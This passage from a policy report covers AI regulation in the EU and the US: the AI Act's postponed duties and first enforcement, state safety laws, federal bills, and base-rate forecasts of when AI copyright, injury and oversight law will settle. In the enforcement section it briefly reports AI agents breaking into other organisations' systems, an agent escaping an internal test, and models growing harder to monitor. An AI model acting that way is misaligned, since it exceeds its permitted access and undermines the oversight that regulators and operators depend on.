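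The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed the duties. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before they would have begun. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

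The regulation also narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure it. The regulation added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, the new dates are no more likely to hold than the old ones. Whether they hold will probably depend on whether the standards are ready, since legislators have already postponed the duties once because standards were missing and could hardly refuse to do so again for the same reason.

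### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models became enforceable on time. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of these models, and national authorities supervise most other systems. Every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

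The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine, and fines for breaking the AI Act's rules for these models can reach 3% of annual turnover.

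The requests came a few weeks after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

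Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the exemption covers an agent that escapes from an internal test. The Commission can answer that makers of the most advanced models must reduce systemic risks arising from development as well as from use. The text supports both readings, and only the EU's courts can settle the question, so the first enforcement of an oversight rule may lead to a lawsuit.

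In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to fully enforce the rules through evaluations, removal from the market and fines. No fine had followed by then.

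### Two earlier EU laws

It is normal for a new EU law to go four months without a fine. The EU's data protection regulation, which limits what companies may do with personal information, took four years from proposal to enactment and two more before it applied. The French regulator imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google, eight months after the regulation began to apply. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act was slower. The Commission sent the social network X a formal request for information in October 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. That was the first decision under the law to find a breach (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

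| Law | Proposal | Enactment | Enforceable duty | First large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulation | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | January 2019 |
| Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | August 2023 (largest platforms) | December 2025 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021, but without these duties | June 2024 | August 2026 | None yet |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Not yet possible |

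The data protection regulation took a little over six years to go from proposal to enforceable duty, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will take six years and eight months if the new date holds. Unlike those duties, the data protection regulation began to apply on the date the EU originally set. It also replaced a 1995 directive, so companies and regulators already knew most of its concepts, whereas the AI Act had no predecessor.

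A dispute can continue for years after a regulator issues a fine. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in July 2021. A court there upheld the decision in March 2025, and Amazon could still appeal.

### The American states

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so the states have written their own. California's SB 53 was the first aimed at the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed this one a year later. Since 1 January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It became enforceable about a year after it was introduced, five years faster than the EU's high-risk rules, but it requires much less.

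New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite parts of it, mainly to bring it closer to California's law. The AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the act's start date as 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). California's law does not require audits.

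Colorado's 2024 law aimed to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and put duties on both the developers of such systems and the companies using them. It was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators delayed it to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May, six weeks before the new date, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as shifting the focus from the technology to its results.

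Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law in April. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the suit and that the state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October. This left Colorado companies at most about two months between the hearing and the start date.

### Congress and the override

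Some in Washington want to stop states from regulating AI. A federal statute can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the states' laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

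The bills before Congress differ mostly in how much power they would give the government. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). In October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

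The court requirement would protect a developer from a hasty or political order, but a judge would have to weigh, perhaps within days, technical evidence about a harm that had not yet happened. In Europe the Commission can act first and defend its decision in court afterwards.

None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That makes a sweeping override less likely, but the president can veto any bill the new Congress passes.

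| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU bans and duties on general-purpose models | In force and enforceable |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Enacted, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, starts January 2027 |
| Illinois safety law | Signed July 2026 |
| Colorado's replacement law | Enacted, starts January 2027; enforcement suspended as of October |
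| Schatz–Warner bill | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately, under revision |

### How often the rules moved

Changes to a rule before it applies are a direct sign of instability, and they are easy to count. They do not reopen the rule, because nobody had yet come to rely on it as settled. The table covers seven AI laws that had a fixed start date, including three narrower state laws on labelling, hiring and layoffs.

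| Law | First start date | Actual or current start date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | August 2026 and August 2027 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 16 and 12 months |
| Colorado AI law | February 2026 | January 2027, after replacement | 11 months |
| New York RAISE Act | About March 2026 | January 2027, after amendment | About 9 months |
| California SB 942 (labels on AI content) | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 months |
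| California SB 53 | January 2026 | January 2026 | None |
| Illinois HB 3773 (AI in employment) | January 2026 | January 2026 | None |
| Connecticut's AI law (including notices of AI-related layoffs) | October 2026 | October 2026 | None |

Legislators postponed four of the seven AI laws. The sample is small and leans towards laws that made the news, as delayed laws tend to do. Legislators also delay laws on other subjects. The EU, for example, has twice put off its law against importing goods linked to deforestation.

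Whether AI rules take effect on time seems to depend more on the kind of duty than on the place. The EU and Colorado both postponed their rules on automated decisions about people, which affect thousands of employers, banks and schools as well as the software's makers. Rules that mainly require a few large developers to publish or report information have mostly begun on time in both Europe and California, though not in New York.

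### Acting early or waiting

Rinehart (2025) argues for delay in *The Value of Waiting* using an idea from finance. A company that can invest now or later holds what economists call a real option, which is valuable because the company may learn more before it commits. Rinehart argues that a legislature holds a similar option and gives it up by passing a law, so a bill should do enough good to outweigh both its direct costs and the value of the lost flexibility. He adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, since the federal government alone already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents.

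Dickinson, who favours relying on general law, also argues that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it, and that American agencies must go through so many procedures to change a rule that outdated ones stay in place.

Legislators fixed the start date for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties before anyone had written the standards, and companies spent two years preparing for a deadline that was dropped nine days before it fell due. Companies in Colorado prepared for two deadlines that were later dropped.

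The case for acting early starts with the risks of waiting, which the finance analogy can hide. A company that delays an investment mostly risks its own money, while a legislature that delays a safety rule leaves other people at risk. The option to regulate can also expire, since rules cost more once businesses depend on a technology, as Collingridge warned. Laws are also less final than the analogy implies. The EU, for example, amended the AI Act about two years after passing it.

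Early laws also let regulators demand answers. Under the Act, the Commission could require OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions after the summer's break-ins, which it could not have done otherwise. Those answers may be less useful than they sound because, according to the open letter that Uuk describes, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

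Rinehart himself writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", though he wants any such rules to be federal. Reporting duties are a form of detection and are easy to revise. His argument is therefore much stronger against detailed rules for particular uses of AI than against a duty to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong.

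## What the past waits imply for AI

Six past disputes suggest roughly a 40% chance that courts or legislators will settle a large legal question about AI by late 2031, nine years after ChatGPT's launch. Copyright, injury and oversight each need a separate estimate.

### From the curve to a forecast

AI's main questions have already stayed open for four years, so the disputes that ended sooner no longer tell us anything about its chances. If S(t) is the share of past disputes that the survival curve shows still open at year t, then a dispute that is open at year t has this chance of settling within the next s years:

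chance = 1 − S(t + s) ÷ S(t)

For AI, t is 4, and taking s as 5 gives the chance of settlement by late 2031. Five of the six main disputes were still open at year 4, so S(4) is 83%, and three were still open after year 9, so S(9) is 50%. The chance is therefore 1 − 50/83, or 40%, which matches the two of those five disputes, file sharing and video recorders, that settled between years 4 and 9. A forecast for the same date made on the day ChatGPT came out would have been 50%, because it would also have counted the internet intermediaries dispute, which settled in three years, faster than AI has.

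The formula works poorly for later dates. The chance stays at 40% for every year until 2057, when AI would reach the 35 years that photocopying took, and then jumps to 60%. It stays flat only because none of the six disputes ended after 10 to 34 years, and a dispute over AI could still end in that range.

Two out of five is also a very small count. A standard correction is to assume beforehand that every settling rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely (a uniform prior) and then update on the cases. This amounts to adding one imaginary settled dispute and one imaginary open one, which gives 3 out of 7, or 43%. The same method gives a 90% range of about 15% to 73%.

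### Which cases count as comparable

The estimate for AI depends on which past technologies are used for comparison and how strictly "settled" is defined. The table shows the calculation for each set of lags.

| Reference class | Open at year 4 | Settled by year 9 | Chance by late 2031 | With uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six main disputes | 5 | 2 | 40% | 43% |
| Same six, shortest reading | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
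| Same six, longest reading | 6 | 1 | 17% | 25% |
| Digital disputes only | 3 | 1 | 33% | 40% |
| Railways, cars and aircraft | 4 | 1 | 25% | 33% |
| All eleven | 9 | 3 | 33% | 36% |
| Rosenblatt and Singer's six music technologies | 6 | 1 | 17% | 25% |

The digital disputes are file sharing, internet intermediaries, sampling and software patents. Two of the four took at least 39 years, although digital disputes might be expected to move fastest and to be the best guide to AI. If the class included only internet disputes, file sharing would be the only case still open at year 4, and one case is too few to calculate a percentage.

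Rosenblatt and Singer's cases look slow at year 9 but much less slow later. Disputes over four of their six technologies had settled by year 18, which would be late 2040 for AI.

Measuring from the first major lawsuit gives a more favorable forecast for AI. Copyright owners first sued over chatbots in 2023, and three of the six main disputes were settled within eight years of their first suit, which gives a 50% chance that the chatbot copyright dispute will be settled by 2031. This starting point is probably better for a dispute already in court, but it is worse for injuries, where people often sue late.

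### Are six cases too few?

Six cases are too few for a precise forecast. Dropping either file sharing or video recorders lowers the 40% estimate to 25%, and dropping any one of photocopying, sampling or software patents raises it to 50%. Narrowing the 90% range to ten percentage points either side would take about 65 comparable disputes, and there may not have been that many.

The six cases still make extreme rates unlikely. Under the uniform prior, the true five-year rate has less than a 4% chance of being above 75% and less than a 2% chance of being below 10%. So the record gives little support to anyone who is confident that AI law will be stable by 2031, or that it won't be. These percentages assume that the six cases are a fair sample, which they are not.

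Eleven disputes with known dates give a weak base rate, but it is better than a lawyer's impression, provided that the forecast keeps its wide range. Such an impression is the usual alternative, and it tends to rest on one or two remembered cases.

### Reasons to expect a faster answer

Far more money is at stake than in most of the earlier disputes. The law on streaming changed once enough money was at stake, but high stakes can also lead to settlements. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, the largest payment so far, ended the case that might have taken the training question to the Ninth Circuit and, if anything, delayed a binding answer.

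The number of parallel suits is a better reason. Davies and Naydonov counted just over 30 generative AI copyright cases in November 2024. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) reports 142 by September 2026. Butterick, a lawyer, helped start this litigation and represents plaintiffs in eight of the cases. The Viacom deal took the question out of the courts for YouTube, but no single deal can do that with so many suits.

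The raw count exaggerates the effect, because a dozen of the leading suits are waiting for one judge in Manhattan. Davies and Naydonov also treat the spread of cases as a cause of delay. The suits they counted were in seven federal trial courts and would go to at least four appeals courts, with the loser likely to appeal each time. Both arguments can be right, because having more courts involved makes both an early first answer and conflicting first answers more likely.

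AI might speed up legal work without ending disputes sooner. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give two reasons in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. In an adversarial system both sides get the new tool, so each produces more for the other to answer. When documents went digital, litigants used the larger volume to put heavier burdens on their opponents. Judges also still have to read the filings and decide, which limits how much time others can save by working faster. Rules on who may practise law are a further obstacle, though they matter more to consumers than to OpenAI or the New York Times.

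Their argument fits the causes of delay in these cases. Much of the wait comes from filing deadlines and full court calendars, so drafting a Supreme Court petition in an hour saves very little time. Software may save more time in trials over chatbot injuries, because the evidence is mostly long chat logs that it can search.

### Reasons to expect a slower one

Out-of-court settlements are the main thing slowing court rulings on AI. They have already ended the best-known chatbot injury case and reduced the number of claims against the song generators.

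The technology may also change before a ruling arrives. Kate Downing, a lawyer interviewed for Tech Brew's *Where the legal battle stands around copyright and AI training*, thought that generative AI might look completely different by the time the Supreme Court considers it. She suggested that the outcome could depend on whether the justices find the technology useful in their own lives. A ruling on how companies trained models in 2023 might leave later methods open to dispute, much as the 1992 statute on digital tape did not cover hard drives.

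Sometimes a newer technology ends a dispute by making it irrelevant, as the compact disc did for home taping. Rosenblatt and Singer doubt that this will happen soon with AI. The gap between YouTube and the first mass-market AI music generators was about as long as the gap between cassettes and compact discs, and they expect the next upheaval in music to be well in the future. If so, lawsuits and business deals will have to end the AI dispute. They decline to predict what Congress will do.

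These reasons roughly cancel out. The parallel suits and measuring the wait from the first lawsuit justify adding a few points for copyright. The late start and the deals are reasons to subtract points for injuries, but families have sued sooner than accident victims did a century ago.

### Training on copyrighted work

So that anyone can check the forecast, the law on training counts as settled when one of three things happens: the Supreme Court decides whether training a generative model on copyrighted work without permission is fair use, Congress answers the question by statute, or the appeals courts in New York and California agree on the answer and the Supreme Court declines to intervene.

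The closest reference class is copyright disputes over new technology. Combining the main cases with the published ones, and leaving out those that overlap, gives ten:

| Dispute | Lag in years |
|---|---|
| Copyright safe harbour for online services | 3 |
| File sharing | 6 |
| User-uploaded video | 8 |
| Video recorders | 9 |
| Java code (*Google v. Oracle*, from the first Android phones) | 13 |
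| On-demand streaming | 17 |
| Photocopying | 35 |
| Music sampling | At least 39 |
| Records | 70 |
| Radio | 71 |

Nine of the ten past disputes were still open at year 4. Three of those nine had settled by year 9, four by year 13 and five by year 17, which gives the AI dispute a 33% chance of being settled by late 2031, 44% by late 2035 and 56% by late 2039.

The progress of the actual cases is a check on this. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a ruling on generative training reaches an appeals court by the end of 2028, an 80% chance that the appeals court then decides by early 2030, and a 50% chance that the Supreme Court then takes a case and rules by summer 2031. Multiplying the three gives 32%. A statute, agreement between the appeals courts or an unusually broad Supreme Court ruling in *Ross* might add 8 points, for a total of 40%.

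Those inputs are judgements, but the record constrains them a little. Davies and Naydonov cite an average of 11.5 months for a civil appeal, and *Ross* took 19 months from trial ruling to appeals ruling. An even chance of Supreme Court review would be far too high for an ordinary case, but the Court took up disputes over five of the six main technologies, and it heard *Google v. Oracle* although no appeals courts disagreed. In *What are the odds the Supreme Court finds AI training is fair*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World predicts that the justices will take the training question because it is too important to ignore. That seems right, though they may wait for several appeals courts to rule.

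### Injuries from chatbots

State courts decide most injury law in the United States, so the event to watch for is a ruling by a large state's top court on whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for harm caused by what the chatbot writes. Passage of a federal statute such as the AI LEAD Act would be another such event.

Four past disputes are comparable to the one over AI. New York settled the carmaker's duty in 8 years, and courts took about 20 years to settle negligence on the railways. Compensation laws for workplace accidents took about half a century, and the dispute over the design of social media feeds has been open for at least 20 years. All four were open at year 4 and only one had been settled by year 9, so the chance that the AI dispute is settled by late 2031 is 25%, or 33% with the uniform prior.

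An estimate of about 30% seems reasonable. California's coordinated proceeding could produce a verdict in 2027 or 2028, but the defendant could settle at any point, and a verdict would need two further appeals before the state's top court could rule. The social media verdict, now on appeal, may reach that court first and answer part of the question.

The slow spread of New York's rule on carmakers suggests that a national rule will take much longer unless Congress writes one.

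The new EU product liability directive already counts software as a product, so the open question in Europe is how national courts will apply it.

### Oversight rules

Europe and the United States need separate forecasts because Europe has a statute and Washington does not.

For the United States, the event is a federal law that puts testing or reporting duties on developers of the most advanced models and has been in force for a year. The reference class is the three transport safety regimes. Aircraft had theirs before the public flew, which leaves railways and cars. Both were unsettled at year 4, and neither was settled by year 9. With a uniform prior, zero out of two gives an estimated 25% chance that a case unsettled at year 4 is settled by year 9.

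The American oversight estimate should be slightly higher, perhaps 30%, because Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, though industry support led to an early federal law for aircraft but not for cars. Disasters and scandals moved Congress faster than anything else, so the timing depends on events that base rates can't predict.

For the EU, a fair estimate is about a 60% chance that, by late 2031, the AI Act's high-risk duties will have been in force for a year without another postponement or rewrite during that year. Transport is a poor guide here because the law already exists. Of the seven AI laws with known start dates, three began on time, one began after a single delay, and three, including this one, have yet to begin. Four out of seven is 57%, and the schedule leaves room for another delay of a year or two.

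| Question | Simple base rate, late 2031 | Adjusted forecast, late 2031 | Adjusted forecast, late 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted work (US) | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| Injuries from chatbots (US, leading state) | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Federal oversight law (US) | 0 of 2 cases | 30% | 50% |
| High-risk duties (EU) | 57% | 60% | 75% |

The 2036 figures are less reliable than the others because they depend on the few long cases. If the three American questions were independent, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one settles by late 2031 and about a 4% chance that all three do. One large federal bill could cover both injuries and oversight, so the questions are not quite independent, and the chance that all three settle is somewhat higher.

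### What other forecasters expected

Davies and Naydonov give the most specific published forecast, 2033. They start from 2022 and add the 11 years that the smartphone suits took. The ten copyright disputes imply only a 33% chance of an answer by then, and the adjusted forecast puts the chance slightly below one half, so 2033 is a reasonable central guess, though a cautious one would be later.

Part of their reasoning has already proved wrong. They saw no reason to think any case would move faster than *Ross*, which took almost five years to produce its main ruling on fair use, but the book authors' suit against Anthropic produced one in ten months. They were right about the later stages, though. More than two years after they wrote, no appeals court has ruled on training generative AI.

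The predictions lawyers gave Tech Brew in spring 2025 have mostly held up so far. Two of the lawyers expected trial judges to disagree, and within months Judges Alsup and Chhabria did. Vincent Allen, a patent and copyright lawyer, thought a final answer was "many years out" and did not expect it to come from Congress. He also expected juries to decide fair use, but so far judges have decided it.

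Predictions for 2026 were more uneven. An outlook carried by LexisNexis predicted a "wave of rulings" on generative AI. Morrison Foerster correctly thought the year was unlikely to bring final answers. It also suggested that the number of cases might peak in 2026, but it is too early to tell. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Fair Use Triangle* (2025) expected no new trial rulings on training before the middle of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Music Piracy, AI Lawsuits Top 2026 Copyright Litigation Calendar* correctly identified *Ross* as the first appeal. The most important pending decision, on the OpenAI motions, had not come by early December.

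Forecasting sites asked narrower questions. In Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025), 104 forecasters gave a 15.5% chance that a court would impose a payment of at least $100 million over training data before 2026. Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus round gave 10%. No court had imposed such a payment by the deadline, but Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The forecasters were right about the courts, but their estimate would have badly misled anyone using it to predict a company's legal costs.

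The same site gave 14% to a licensing requirement for large models in the US or California before 2026, and none came.

Mantic's *Will the legality of AI training on copyrighted works be settled* reproduces a small play-money market that gave a 25% chance that the law would be settled in copyright owners' favour before 2026. That was too high on the base rate alone, because only one of the six main disputes had settled within three years. The need for copyright owners to win made the outcome less likely still.

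### If AI overtakes the experts first

All these estimates assume that over the next decade AI products, like earlier technologies, will stay recognisable while judges consider them. On 10 November 2026 two groups published opposing views that bear on this assumption.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. On that timetable, the change would come before a Supreme Court ruling on training generative AI, since a ruling is very unlikely before 2029.

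Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly society is transformed. Their example is medicine, where drugs that are discovered faster still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They add that finding such a bottleneck should only be the start of the analysis, because institutions can redesign their procedures.

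Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case on the length of lawsuits. Lawsuits take time because of notice periods, hearings and waits for judges, and a better model doesn't shorten any of these. Legislatures could set tighter deadlines or let AI decide small claims, but passing those reforms would also be slow.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, though, a ruling that arrives on the usual schedule may matter less. A decision in 2030 about whether companies were allowed to train on novels in 2023 would still determine who owes money, but it would do little to settle who is responsible for systems that do most professional work. Courts might then face a new dispute, and past waits would be a weaker guide to how long it takes to settle.

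Rapid progress would affect oversight most, because legislators can move quickly when alarmed, as they did after the Prodigy ruling and Ralph Nader's book on cars. If a serious AI accident happened, the 30% estimate for a federal law could be far too low. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but a pause would need rules that do not yet exist.

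### The chance that an answer lasts

A settled rule can reopen. Of the eight rules with known dates, only the 1908 piano-roll ruling changed within ten years, which gives a 20% chance of an early reopening under a uniform prior. The law on training therefore has a 40% chance of settling by late 2031, and about a 32% chance (40% × 80%) of settling by then and staying unchanged for the following ten years. Only about 42% of rules survived 21 years, so the chance that the law settles by late 2031 and lasts that long is about 17%.

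How long a rule lasts probably depends partly on which court made it. The three modern rules that were reopened rested largely on appeals court decisions: the 1998 software patent ruling, the broad reading of section 230, and the test for knowingly helping an infringer. The Supreme Court's 1984 ruling on video recorders still stands. An AI training rule based on agreement between two appeals courts is therefore likely to last less time than one from the Supreme Court, although the piano-roll ruling, which did not last, also came from the Supreme Court. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026* (Kim, 2026) describes a flurry of copyright activity in Congress before the midterm elections, so legislators are at least paying attention to copyright.
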